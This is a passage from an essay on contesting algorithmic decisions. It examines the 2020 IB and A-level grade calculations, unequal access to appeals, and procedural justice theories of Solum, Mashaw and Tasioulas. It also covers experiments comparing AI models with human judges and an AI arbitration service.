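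Ames and colleagues recommend combining good internal management with outside intervention and oversight by the people affected. An audit requires someone outside the agency who is willing to find fault, and unhappy claimants are usually willing to do so.

### The 2020 exam grades

Huq argues in Psyche that individual appeals would favour the well-off, because wealthier families would be more likely to appeal a disappointing grade and might get correct low grades raised by mistake. Appeals would also leave grades that were too high uncorrected. Huq's examples are the International Baccalaureate (IB), a school-leaving qualification used around the world, and English A-levels, both of which replaced exams with calculated grades in 2020.

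#### The International Baccalaureate

The IB calculated each student's grades from their coursework, the grades their school had predicted and data about the school. When the results came out on 5 July, many students got lower grades than they expected. They couldn't appeal the calculation themselves. Times Higher Education's *Controversy erupts over final International Baccalaureate results* quotes a petition in which students asked for an explanation, free re-marking and free retakes.

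At first the IB offered more help with individual grades. It had corrected a coursework mark only if it was out by at least three marks, but Tes' *IB 'concession' over grade appeals* (2020) reported that it would now correct errors of one or two. On 14 July it also let schools submit evidence that the results of a student, a subject or a whole year group were out of line.

According to the International Baccalaureate's *IB update on May 2020 Diploma Programme and Career-related Programme results* (2020), about 700 of 3,020 schools did so. After studying what they sent, the IB changed its grading rule for everyone, and no one's grade went down. The coursework grade became the final grade unless the school had predicted a grade at least two lower. For example, a student with a predicted grade of 6, a coursework grade of 5 and a final grade of 4 moved up to a 5.

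#### The A-levels

In England, schools submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, then had the grades adjusted statistically to keep national results close to those of earlier years. This lowered 39.1% of the schools' A-level grades and raised 2.2%.

Ofqual (2020) announced in June that students could appeal only through their school or college, if they believed it or the exam board hadn't followed the process correctly. Schools could appeal if they thought something systemic had gone wrong with their results. They couldn't appeal simply because they disagreed with the statistical method that many people were angry about.

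Ofqual never found out how well these appeals would work, because the government abandoned the calculated grades four days after students got their A-level results on 13 August. Every student instead received the higher of the school's grade and the calculated one. In the UK government's *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, said the method had caused more unfairness than an appeals process could reasonably resolve. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, Taylor (2020) apologised and acknowledged that relying on schools to appeal had burdened teachers.

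#### Who gained

Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) shows the share of A-level entries that received an A or better at each stage. Independent schools in England are private and mostly charge fees, while comprehensives are state schools that don't select by ability.

| Type of school | 2019 exams | 2020 calculated | 2020 final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
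| Comprehensive | 19.5% | 22.1% | 32.7% |
| Sixth-form college | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |

Calculated grades rose more at independent schools than at the other two types of school, partly because of an exemption for small classes. Ofqual kept the schools' own grades when a class was too small for reliable statistics, and those grades tended to be generous. About 8.3% of independent schools' entries were in such classes, compared with 0.6% at sixth-form colleges. Ofqual nevertheless found no evidence of systematic bias against disadvantaged students in either the calculated or the final grades. The pattern by type of school therefore gives only limited support to Huq's supposition that the method favoured wealthier schools.

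The final remedy reached every student without anyone having to appeal, but the gap between independent and comprehensive schools grew from 26.6 percentage points under the calculated grades to 27.7 under the final ones. The remedy probably also produced many wrongful grants. The national share of A grades rose by 12.9 points in a year, although nobody can say which students would have earned them because nobody sat the exams. The government had to lift its limits on university places to make room.

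Grades that are too high are also hard to discover through complaints. Schools Week's *Exams 2020 no evidence poorer pupils disadvantaged concludes Ofqual* (2020) reported that around 6,300 entries for GCSEs, the exams English pupils usually take at 16, might have received inflated grades. Most of the pupils concerned were at independent schools. They had no reason to appeal, and an auditor looking at all the results was much more likely to notice the inflated grades.

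Neither dispute properly tests Huq's claim about wealthy families. England reversed its policy before many appeals could be processed, and the IB's account doesn't break down the 700 schools by wealth. Huq's concern about access still seems justified, because students depended on their school to act for them. Even after England's reversal, the UK government's *Student guide to appeals malpractice maladministration complaints summer 2020* (2020) required the school to make any appeal, although a school that refused had to let another staff member reconsider the decision.

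The IB case weakens the conclusion Huq draws from unequal access, because unequal access to appeals matters most when only the people who appeal can benefit. Fewer than a quarter of schools asked for a review, but students at the other schools also got the new rule.

### Who gets a person's attention

People with money or status may not need to appeal, because they can avoid the tool. Lévesque's *Analog Privilege* uses its title phrase for an unearned ability to bypass AI and get personal treatment from a human. For example, a family that uses public insurance to pay for mental health care may end up in data that a child-welfare tool searches for signs of mistreatment, while a family that pays a private therapist does not. Lévesque also describes social media companies that moderate most posts automatically but give prominent users human review.

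Appeals can reproduce this inequality even if everyone has the same right to file one. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) notes that low-income people find it especially hard to contest government decisions. Many can't afford a lawyer, free legal services have little capacity, and the paperwork takes time away from work or caring for relatives. Landau and colleagues recommend simpler procedures and clearer explanations, which would help people who already know something is wrong.

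An agency could also choose some cases for review itself, starting with those in which a mistake would do the most harm. That would reach people who never appeal. It would also expose more correct decisions to mistaken reversals, but dividing reviewers' time between appeals and cases the agency selects makes more sense than using it all for appeals.

### Evidence for an appeal

An explanation of a decision often isn't enough to challenge it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73. They know why the decision went against them, but they can't check the score or see whether a correction would have changed the decision.

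Stewart distinguishes five ways in which contesting a decision can fail. People may not know the reason for the decision, or may know it but lack the evidence to test it. They may have evidence but nowhere to take it. They may be able to appeal, but without clear standards for winning. They may also win and get no correction. Laws that require explanations deal mainly with the first problem.

To address the lack of evidence, Stewart proposes "counterfactual interrogation rights", which would let people rerun a tool with altered facts and see whether the result changes, without requiring the owner to reveal the code. With this right, Michigan claimants whose wages MiDAS had averaged could have entered their actual wages for each week worked and zero for the other weeks. If the apparent overlap with benefits had disappeared, they could have taken both results to a hearing.

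Stewart collected 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions, 120 of which had been resolved. People succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved disputes in which they had some access to evidence about the tool, and in only 1 of the 11 in which they had none. As Stewart acknowledges, these figures don't measure how much access helps, because the cases that reach court or a regulator are unusual. Many came from published enforcement actions and settlements, which tend to be about successes.

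The coding also favours the result. Stewart counted a borderline case as having partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims, for instance that a tool penalised applicants over 50. Plaintiffs who can be that specific probably have stronger cases anyway.

The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup, whose hiring software had filtered out older applicants. The agency found the pattern by comparing results across many people. With a right to query the software, a single applicant could have changed only the date of birth and checked whether the result changed.

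Queries have limits too. Someone could use them to work out which false answer gets a claim approved, so Stewart would allow only licensed representatives to run them in high-risk areas. The agency would also need to keep the version of the tool that made the decision, since a retrained version might give a different result. Landau and colleagues recommend keeping such records for any government tool that people can contest.

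Good evidence doesn't help people if the law gives them no grounds to win. In six of Stewart's cases, plaintiffs had full access to evidence about online platforms but lost because Section 230, a US law, protected the companies from liability. A query also can't show that a tool is predicting the wrong thing. It can show exactly how a teacher's score would change with different test results, but not whether those results are a good measure of teaching.

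### Turning appeals into repairs

When an appeal succeeds, the reviewer could record whether the error came from that person's file or from a rule the tool applies to everyone. If a Michigan judge had reversed a finding because of wage averaging, the agency could have searched for every other claim with averaged wages, stopped collecting penalties on those claims, and recalculated them, without the claimants having to appeal or even know about the problem.

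If a reviewer reverses a decision because they misunderstood the rule, reopening every similar case may also turn thousands of correct decisions into wrong ones. It would be safer to check a sample of those cases first and suspend any penalties in the meantime. Someone outside the agency should also see how it classifies successful appeals, because the agency can save money by calling a fault a one-off instead of reopening thousands of files.

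Appeals can guide audits even when no single case reveals a faulty rule. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies track the number and subject of the challenges they receive, and be prepared to redesign or withdraw a tool that attracts many. A low number is much less informative, since people may not know they can appeal or may have given up. Auditors could use complaints to decide what to look for, and random samples to estimate how common each fault is.

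People can also complain together and share the cost of lawyers and experts. Wagner (2025) argues that a 2022 ruling, *Skaar v. McDonough*, effectively ended class actions in veterans' appeals by imposing new requirements on the members of a class. Wagner proposes that the Board of Veterans' Appeals create its own procedure for deciding many claims at once, and that the court above it adopt rules for joining similar cases.

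A group procedure would ease Huq's worry about unequal access, because one well-represented claimant could win a correction for people who couldn't have brought a case alone. It works best when the same fault has harmed everyone in the same way, as wage averaging did. The applicant whose work experience doesn't appear in any database would still need someone to review the application individually.

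## Does being heard matter if the outcome stays the same?

Most of the benefits of appeals described so far are good results, such as a wrong record being corrected or an agency discovering that it has been averaging wages. An outcome-based justification defends a procedure by what it produces, such as fewer errors or greater compliance. A procedural justification defends it by how it treats the person, whatever the result. The two usually support the same hearings, so telling them apart requires looking at cases where a hearing would not have changed the result.

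Suppose an English council unlawfully approves a shopping mall without consulting nearby residents, who then sue. Under a 2015 law, the judge must refuse them a remedy if the council would very probably have approved the mall anyway, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting one. Before that, judges could refuse a remedy only if the same result was inevitable, and even then they could choose to grant one. *Why Fair Procedures Always Make a Difference* argues that the best defence of the 2015 rule is the view that fair procedures matter only because they lead to the right outcome, and that this view is too narrow.

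The rule can also be criticized on outcome-based grounds. A judge who estimates what the council would have done has to guess what the residents would have said, because the council never asked them.

### Perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice

*Procedural Justice* (Solum, 2004) starts from the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between three kinds of procedural justice. One of these, perfect procedural justice, requires an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to reach it. For example, if two people want equal shares of a cake, one can cut it and let the other choose first, which gives the cutter a strong reason to cut equal slices.

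Imperfect procedural justice has an independent standard for the right outcome, but no procedure is sure to meet it. Rawls's example is a criminal trial, which should convict only the guilty but sometimes gets it wrong. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard. If people freely make a series of fair bets, the final distribution of money is fair whatever it is, because the procedure was fair.

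A benefits decision is a case of imperfect procedural justice, because the law sets out who qualifies but the agency can get it wrong even if it follows every step. A lottery for ten apartments among fifty families with equally strong claims would be closer to pure procedural justice, since there is no correct list of winners.

A hearing about benefits may matter for reasons other than finding the right answer. Rawls's categories concern whether a right answer exists independently of the procedure, and leave open whether the state owes people anything besides that answer. Solum rejects the view that a fair process is all that matters, because even a careful hearing can reach the wrong result if nobody presents a crucial fact. Participation could still be one of several things that matter.

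### What a hearing might be for

People who say that everyone deserves a hearing may mean that hearings improve decisions, or that hearings make people more willing to accept and obey decisions. Or they may mean that the state owes people a hearing as a form of respect, even if it has neither effect.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Whether hearings improve decisions depends on what the person knows and how well the reviewer uses it, as with Catherine Taylor's missing tattoo. If a hearing were certain to leave the result unchanged, the claim that hearings improve decisions would give no reason to hold one.

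#### Acceptance and obedience

*Voice, control, and procedural justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) reports an experiment in which students worked towards a target that an experimenter set. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some could do so only afterwards, and some had no say. The students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure was the fairest, but those who spoke too late to affect the target still thought the procedure was fairer than those who had no say did. Students' sense of control over the target explained only part of the benefit of speaking.

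People seem to like being heard for reasons beyond getting their way. But a student with a target to meet has much less at stake than someone who may lose an income, and the experiment measured how fair the procedure felt, not whether anyone obeyed the law.

The psychologist Tom Tyler argues, in a passage that Solum quotes, that people defer to rules mainly because of how they think the authorities made them, and less because of what the rules say. *Why Fair Procedures Always Make a Difference* cites a 1989 study by Tyler and two colleagues, which found that people's faith in the justice system depended much more on fair procedures than on favourable results. If this also holds for benefits, an agency has a practical reason to listen, because people who accept an order to repay money may repay it without being chased.

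Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep challenged this conclusion in a 2017 review. They accepted that people who feel fairly treated are more likely to comply with the law, but argued that research had not shown that fair treatment causes them to comply. Someone who already trusts officials may be more likely both to describe a hearing as fair and to pay what the officials demand. An agency could test this by randomly offering hearings to some of the people it orders to repay money and comparing the share of each group that pays.

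Studies of felt fairness can help an agency decide what is worth paying for, but even a strong effect on compliance wouldn't show that the state owes anyone a hearing. Solum distinguishes between a procedure that people feel is legitimate and one that gives them a reason to accept its results. An agency can produce the feeling by deception. For example, it could train officials to nod, take careful notes and then throw the notes away. If the feeling were all that mattered, this would be a successful hearing. A person can also leave a fair hearing convinced that it was rigged.

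### Respect for the person

Jerry Mashaw argued in 1974 that hearings couldn't secure accuracy. In a 1981 article that Huq quotes, he gave a different reason to care about procedure, writing that people need to explain and justify their actions and that losing the chance to do so "denies our self-worth".

Mashaw's *Due Process in the Administrative State*, reviewed by Cass (1986), turned this idea into a "dignitary" theory of due process. Its main principle is that the state must not use its power to subject one person to another's will. Consent protects people from this, and so do general rules that apply to everyone. Respect also requires decisions that are understandable, rational and consistent. Mashaw also counts participation and privacy as parts of dignity.

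Accuracy also matters under this theory, because people can't plan their lives if officials ignore the facts. MiDAS would fail badly by this standard, because it sent generic emails and disregarded claimants' denials.

A better tool might do rather well, though, since it could apply clear rules to everyone in the same way. Mashaw accepts several kinds of process as legitimate, including bureaucratic administration, which must be rational and efficient, and adjudication, which must be fair. The theory therefore supports a hearing more strongly for some decisions than for others. According to Cass, Mashaw also admits that claims to respect must be weighed against other claims, and the theory offers no obvious way to do this.

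T.R.S. Allan, a legal scholar at Cambridge, ties respect more closely to citizenship in *Procedural Fairness and the Duty of Respect* (1998). In the passages that Huq quotes, Allan describes participation as a way for people to exercise moral responsibility as equal citizens, and says the law's moral claim to their allegiance depends on that participation. A state can make people obey by threatening them. If it also wants them to believe they ought to obey, it has to treat them as people who are owed a justification, which is hard to do without letting them respond.

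#### Why obey a decision you know is wrong?

Solum's argument starts from the fact that every legal system makes mistakes and expects the people it wrongs to comply anyway. Suppose someone who knows they did nothing wrong is ordered, like Patti Jo Cahoo, to repay benefits and pay a large penalty, and the order becomes final. Why should they think they have a duty to pay?

Solum concludes that a wrong decision can bind people only if they had a meaningful chance to take part, in a process that strikes a reasonable balance between accuracy and cost. He calls this the "participatory legitimacy thesis". Correctness can't explain why people must comply with a wrong decision. Nor can their satisfaction with the process, since feelings don't create a duty to pay.

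A defender of accurate tools might reply that the person would have agreed in advance to whichever system made the fewest mistakes. Solum answers first that the most accurate system overall can still do worse than another on cases like this person's, and second that someone choosing in advance might have insisted on a right to be heard as well as on accuracy. The first answer is about outcomes, and the second, though possible, will mostly persuade people who already think being heard matters.

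Solum explains well what a chance to speak changes. People can reasonably complain that nobody considered their argument if they never had the chance to raise it, but not if they chose not to. Only an opportunity is required, so people may decline it, speak through a representative or settle. But Michigan claimants who learned of a fraud finding too late to appeal had not declined the opportunity.

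Solum supports the thesis by comparing court decisions with laws. Most people would deny that a benevolent dictator's laws are legitimate, even if they are excellent. Legislatures don't give everyone affected by a law a personal hearing, but citizens can vote for the people who write it.

Solum also imagines a secret criminal court that always reaches the right verdict but doesn't let the defendant attend or send in a statement. Solum argues that this court treats even a defendant who knows they are guilty unfairly. Many people will agree, but it is hard to know why. Real secret courts are dangerous, and people may still distrust this one even when told to assume that it is reliable.

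Another example avoids this problem. Your colleagues exclude you from a meeting without good reason, but you like what they decide and have a more pleasant afternoon than you would have had there. Solum thinks you still have a complaint. This seems right, but you were already entitled to attend. Solum makes the same point against theories based on dignity, arguing that exclusion insults only someone who had a right to be there, so the insult can't create the right. By that reasoning, the example can't show that an outsider has a right to attend.

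The argument from legitimacy is strongest when the state orders someone to do something, such as pay a penalty. It is weaker when an agency refuses an application, because the applicant has little to obey, although they still have to treat the matter as closed. Solum's theory is also about civil courts and final decisions. It wouldn't necessarily require a hearing before an agency stops a benefit, as long as the person can get one before the decision becomes binding.

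### Huq's objections

Huq doubts that participation for its own sake can justify a right to a human decision, partly because people often don't participate personally. Even in American criminal trials, where the right to take part looks strongest, most defendants speak through lawyers. Those who represent themselves must follow complicated rules they may not understand. Huq concludes that the law mainly protects people's choice of a lawyer, not participation itself.

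Choosing who speaks for you is a way of taking part. Solum imagines a court that refuses to let a competent adult dispute a debt and appoints a guardian to do it instead. The guardian does an excellent job, and the adult is happy to have the free time. Solum thinks that if the adult then loses and knows the court made a mistake, they have good reason to deny that the process was legitimate. A lawyer you hired and can instruct doesn't raise the same problem, even if the lawyer is no more skilled than the guardian.

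Huq also argues that hearings can be humiliating. In a crowded welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may judge you in a few minutes, discuss your failings in public, and dislike you for no good reason. A machine's impersonal judgment might protect your dignity better. This is a serious objection to forcing people into hearings, but a weaker one to offering them, since people can decline. Still, an offer of a humiliating hearing isn't worth much, so an agency that offers hearings has to hold decent ones. It could also let people respond in writing.

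Finally, Huq suggests that the demand for human review may be "little more than an aesthetic preference" about how we deal with officials. Another program might explain a tool's result better than a person could, and our children may find it normal to deal only with machines. But this is mostly an objection to wanting a human reviewer, and someone who doesn't care who or what listens could still object to a decision made without considering their side of the story.

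David Rosenberg makes a similar objection to hearings themselves. Writing about lawsuits over mass injuries, he calls the wish for an individual process a "subjective taste" that people should pay for themselves. Solum replies that this assumes what it is supposed to prove. You could equally call free speech a taste for making noise and ask people to pay for it. This reply shows that Rosenberg hasn't refuted a right to participate, but it doesn't establish one.

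In a footnote, Huq doubts that these objections fully answer Allan. If Allan's claim is simply that a state is legitimate only when people can take part personally in decisions about them, examples from existing law can't refute it. Huq doesn't find that claim compelling, but offers no general theory of legitimacy to replace it. More data on error rates won't resolve this disagreement about what makes state power legitimate.

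### A hearing that can't change anything

Suppose an agency gives every claimant an hour with a courteous official who listens but cannot change the decision, and nobody else will ever learn what the claimant said. The legal economist Louis Kaplow used a similar case to question whether hearings have any value apart from their results. Kaplow suspects that few people would want such a hearing. He also points out that winners rarely complain that nobody heard them, which suggests that the losers are really complaining about the result.

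Solum agrees that the sham hearing is worthless, but denies that a hearing is valuable only because it makes decisions more accurate. A vote, for example, has value only if it can count towards the result, but it doesn't have to change who wins. Your vote is a sham if officials throw your ballot away uncounted, but not if they count it and your candidate loses by a million votes.

In the same way, a hearing needs an official who can change the decision and is willing to consider doing so, even if the official privately thinks a change is very unlikely. On Solum's view, a hearing with a 1% chance of correcting an error could satisfy the same basic right as one with a 2% chance, whereas the second would be worth twice as much, other things being equal, if hearings were valuable only for correcting errors. Participation can therefore be valuable without changing the outcome, as long as it could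 have changed it.

This fits awkwardly with Solum's own remark that some people want to object to a law on principle, even when they know the objection can't succeed. A hopeless hearing may still be valuable to them because it puts their protest on record. But an agency couldn't defend a sham hearing by pointing out that people were free to protest at it.

Shams like this occur in practice. When MiDAS issued a finding without anyone reading the statement a claimant had added to the questionnaire, the statement couldn't affect that finding. A later hearing could also be partly a sham if the reviewer had to accept averaged wages, because the claimant could describe every week of work without any chance of changing the result on that point.

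The test also separates respect from acceptance. In the 1990 experiment, students felt better about the process even when they spoke too late to change anything. An agency that owed people respect would have a reason to prefer a real hearing to a convincing fake, which it would lack if it cared only about acceptance.

### If the tool becomes nearly perfect

If a tool got only one in 10,000 of its refusals wrong, staff who reviewed every refusal would need a ratio of more than 9,999 under the break-even rule to avoid adding errors. The argument that hearings improve decisions would then justify very few hearings, mainly for people with decisive new evidence. The agency would also need to check regularly that the tool was still that accurate.

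Whether the argument from acceptance supports hearings may depend on whether people trust the tool. If they came to trust it, they might accept its decisions without a hearing. Otherwise, hearings might still be worth their cost, although an agency could find that a clear explanation satisfied people for less money.

The kind of explanation people need depends on what it is for. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) ask whether an explanation must reflect how an AI system actually reached its result or whether a plausible approximation is enough. An approximation might reassure someone, but it could lead a person who wants to challenge the result to argue against reasons the system never used. Metikoš and van Domselaar also ask whether courts should accept a less accurate system if people can understand it better. Someone who cares only about errors would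 usually say no, while someone who thinks the state owes people a chance to answer might accept some loss of accuracy.

The argument from respect still holds, because it doesn't depend on the error rate. The nearly perfect tool will still wrong somebody, and that person can still ask why they should accept the result. But if the tool were perfect, a hearing with the power to change its decisions could only make them worse, and a hearing without that power would be worthless by the sham-hearing test. Solum's infallible secret court raises the same problem. Letting the defendant speak would be fairer only if it might influence the judges, and that could lead them to a wrong verdict.

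Someone who thinks the state owes people a hearing could accept a few extra errors for the sake of respect. That is easier to defend when the error is an undeserved benefit payment than when it is the release of a dangerous defendant, who may harm someone else.

A hearing could also address whether a rule is lawful and whether it should apply to a situation that the people who wrote it never considered. A tool can't settle either question by applying the rule perfectly. Huq would object that some people who raise such questions are asking for mercy, which nobody has a right to. That objection applies to someone who admits owing the money and hopes the agency will waive the debt, but not to someone who argues that the law doesn't allow the agency to collect it.

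In disputes about facts, the agency could let a hearing change the result only by adding evidence. The claimant would supply the missing evidence, someone would verify it, and the tool would decide the case again. The claimant could then influence the result, but no reviewer could overturn a correct decision on a hunch. Whether this would count as being heard depends partly on whether a person can be heard by a machine.

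## Does the one who listens have to be human?

A hearing is a sham if nothing the claimant says can change the result, so the decider must be able to take in the claimant's account, ask about unclear parts, and reach a different result if the answers justify one. A machine could meet these requirements. MiDAS couldn't, because its logic trees used only the answers that claimants picked from a list. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can do so at least in a basic way. It can process a letter or a faxed form, ask the sender follow-up questions, and give written reasons for its conclusion.

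An agency could check whether an automated hearing was real by running the same file through the system twice with one argument changed. If no argument ever changed the result, the hearing would be a sham. This check is harder to run on an official, who would remember the first version of the file.

A right to be heard doesn't by itself include a right to a human decider. People who want a human decider need a further argument, and it has to hold even if the machine is just as accurate.

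### What has changed since 2020

Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* dealt with tools that classify people from a fixed set of inputs. Adding a missing fact to those inputs takes time and does little for someone whose circumstances are rare, but a language model doesn't need the same redesign. Someone with an unusual work history can describe it and attach evidence, and the model can take both into account the same day. (It may still handle rare cases badly, and their rarity makes this hard to test.)

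This mostly strengthens Huq's case. Missing facts were among the best reasons to send a file to a person, and the tool itself may now be able to collect them. But Huq's objection that appeals take staff time away from repairing the tool is weaker if a machine hears the appeals.

Huq also expected machines to remain incapable of moral judgment for the foreseeable future. Language models can now write moral arguments, but experiments suggest they don't respond to moral considerations the way judges do.

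### AI judges in experiments

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a test that 31 US federal judges had already taken, a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy didn't. Law students had responded in the same way, while the judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to act more like the judges, but none worked.

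GPT-4o dates from 2024, but the pattern held in later experiments, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report on a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. In one experiment, human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. The judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, whereas the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. Posner wasn't entirely reassured, and asked whether the audience would want law students to be judges.

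Whether the listener has to be human probably depends on the decision. If the law fixes who qualifies for a benefit, a likeable claimant shouldn't do better than an unlikeable one with the same record, so a listener who feels no sympathy has an advantage. In sentencing, many people think youth or remorse should count. A strict rule-follower can consider these if the rules mention them, as some sentencing guidelines do, but can't show mercy for a reason the rules leave out.

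AI models also agree with one another more than judges do. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, who sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less. Human judges can be alarmingly inconsistent. In a study of US asylum cases, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, even though the cases were randomly assigned.

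But decisions can be consistent and still wrong. That study measured accuracy against the retired judges' average sentence, which isn't necessarily just. Having one model decide everything also carries a practical risk. People could see that something was wrong with asylum decisions from the gap between 5% and 88%. If a single model had refused 95% of applicants, there would have been no lenient judge to compare it with.

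### AI in real disputes

The best-documented attempt to use AI for real disputes is in private arbitration, where two sides agree to accept a decision from someone other than a court. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR, 2025) announced an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that require only documents.

National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes how AAA-ICDR's AI arbitrator works. Both sides must opt in. They upload their arguments and evidence, and AAA-ICDR assigns a human arbitrator. The AI then summarises the case, and each side can point out mistakes in the summary. After the arbitrator reviews the summary and comments, the AI drafts a legal analysis and a decision, which the arbitrator revises if necessary and finalises. AAA-ICDR reports that it trained the system on more than 1,500 past decisions, and that early tests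 suggest it cuts costs by 35–45% and time by 20–25%.

Letting people correct the summary is a good feature that many human hearings lack. People can see how the decider has understood their case while they can still object. In Michigan, a summary that listed averaged wages would have shown the claimant what to dispute.

This system is still far from a machine that decides benefit claims. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), it had not issued its first award by March 2026. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) notes that the human arbitrator is responsible for the award, and that AAA-ICDR considers the tool unsuitable for disputes with live witnesses or complex facts. Many disputes about benefit fraud depend on what someone intended, and establishing that may require a witness.

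Dechert also advises parties to write for the AI, using clear headings and exhibits in a logical order. Construction companies can pay someone to do that. An agency that held AI hearings for benefit claimants would need to check that a muddled letter got the same result as a tidy one with the same facts.

### Do the reasons explain the decision?

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has proposed that AI could replace judges if its opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers as well as human judges' opinions do. In his view, only the result matters, not how it was reached. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues that this view leaves out part of what makes a legal decision valuable.

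Tasioulas starts from the idea that officials should decide according to the law they have announced, so that people can plan their lives with it in mind. A decision might match the law by luck, without being based on it. Researchers found that a system for telling wolves from huskies relied on whether the picture contained snow. Its answers could be mostly right, but snow isn't a reason to call an animal a wolf. Similarly, software can predict the outcome of patent lawsuits from facts such as the names of the judges and law firms, which aren't legal reasons for the result.

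On this view, an explanation must be available and understandable to the person affected. It must also justify the decision in law, and that justification must have helped produce the result. Language models do well on understandability because they can write in plain English, but the last condition is harder to meet. In the 2026 lecture, Posner said that AI systems give plausible legal arguments, but that it isn't clear whether those arguments motivate their decisions. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) goes further, calling current AI legal interpretation a "Potemkin" version, an attractive front with nothing behind it.

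Human judges have some of the same trouble. Posner also described a gap between how judges justify their decisions and how they make them. Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about their own reasons. If the objection is only that we can't verify the reasons, it applies to both kinds of judge, though perhaps not equally.

An agency could partly avoid the problem by giving the language model a smaller job. The model could take a claimant's account, request documents and identify the relevant facts. Once someone had verified those facts, a simple set of published rules could determine the result. The agency could then explain accurately how the rules had produced the result, and the claimant could check the facts and the calculation. This would suit a dispute about wages better than one about whether someone deserves prison.

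### Who answers for the decision?

Tasioulas thinks that even if a machine gave reasons that really explained its decisions, it couldn't be answerable for them. A human judge can decide whether to support the legal system, whether to follow the law in this case, and whether a particular result is correct. Having made those commitments, the judge can take responsibility for the decision. In Tasioulas's view, a machine that can't step back and choose its commitments can't do this.

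Tasioulas accepts that the people who design a system, choose its data and decide to use it have a responsibility for what it does, but thinks it is a different kind of responsibility from that of someone who decides an individual case. The people who adopted MiDAS answered to claimants as a group. None of them had decided that Patti Jo Cahoo in particular was a fraud and was prepared to defend that conclusion to her.

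Tasioulas adds that a trial involves reciprocity. The defendant tries to show that they acted lawfully, the judge has to show that the judgment is lawful, and both use their reason to apply the same law. Tasioulas compares this with Plato's description of two kinds of doctor. One prescribes to slaves without discussion, while the other explains the illness to free citizens and persuades them to accept the cure. Even if both prescribe the right medicine, the second treats the patient as a partner.

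#### Bearing the moral weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka (2026) argues that when a judge sends someone to prison for life, or an insurer refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, a person who understands what this means for the one affected should make the decision and communicate it. For Susienka, passing on a machine's conclusion isn't enough, even if every human expert would have agreed with it, because it lacks "recognition respect", a philosopher's term for the respect people are owed simply because they are people.

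The argument applies most clearly where a relationship already exists. Doctors have duties to their patients and judges have duties to defendants, so a doctor or judge who hands the decision to a machine leaves that duty undone. Susienka adds that the people who hand over such decisions also lose something. Judges who never have to face the person they are punishing, for example, may stop asking whether the punishment is right.

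Susienka also argues that a statistical prediction is a report about similar people, and so doesn't address the individual. This argument is weaker, because an experienced judge also relies on what similar people have done, and a language model can use facts that are true of only one person, such as Catherine Taylor's lack of an ankle tattoo. The claim about moral weight doesn't depend on this argument, because someone could want a human to face them even if the machine had considered every detail of their life.

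#### Judges who could be in your place

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, the people who judge others should be subject to the same kind of judgment. A juror can think "that could be me", but a machine will never stand trial. They chose this argument because they expected machines to become more accurate than people, which would undermine any defence of human judges based on results.

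The argument fits their main example, the criminal jury, well. It fits a welfare office less well, since a senior official with a secure salary may have little prospect of claiming unemployment benefits. If the ability to change places is what matters, a panel that included former claimants would be better than an official.

Shany, in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, worries that letting machines decide people's fates could suggest that machines rank above people, because whoever decides your fate has power over you. That may depend on who controls the machine. A claimant who can have the result set aside hardly ranks below the machine. The worry is more serious if officials treat the machine's results as beyond question.

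Daniel Solove and Hideyuki Matsumi make a less philosophical argument in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024). They say that machines give more weight to what can be counted, and that leaving out the rest changes the decision. For example, a tool that predicts reoffending can lead a judge to think mostly about risk when the law also asks what the offender deserves. Language models can handle descriptions as well as numbers, which weakens the point about counting, but automating a moral question can still replace it with an easier one.

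### Jurors who send a replacement

These arguments are difficult to test against real systems, because a real machine might make more mistakes than a human. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) instead imagine that scientists can build a model of any juror that reaches exactly the verdict the juror would have reached, using the same rules of reasoning. Courts select jurors as usual and then let them go home, and the models decide the case.

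Grant and colleagues think that using a machine to convict someone would wrong them, even if the verdict and the reasoning were the same as a human's. Since the wrong can't lie in either, they conclude that some decisions require "agential consideration", meaning that a moral agent must think the case through and take responsibility for the result. For a criminal conviction, that agent should probably be a fellow citizen, and even a conscious machine might not be enough.

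The example also tests Tasioulas's point about distance. Each juror knowingly relies on a model for one defendant's trial, so a particular person could accept responsibility for the verdict. If that still seems inadequate, as it does to Grant and colleagues, the reason must be that nobody has thought about the defendant. Some readers will instead suspect that it seems inadequate only because it is hard to believe the models are perfect. The example of the infallible secret court raises the same doubt, and neither example can fully remove it.

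#### What a machine could satisfy

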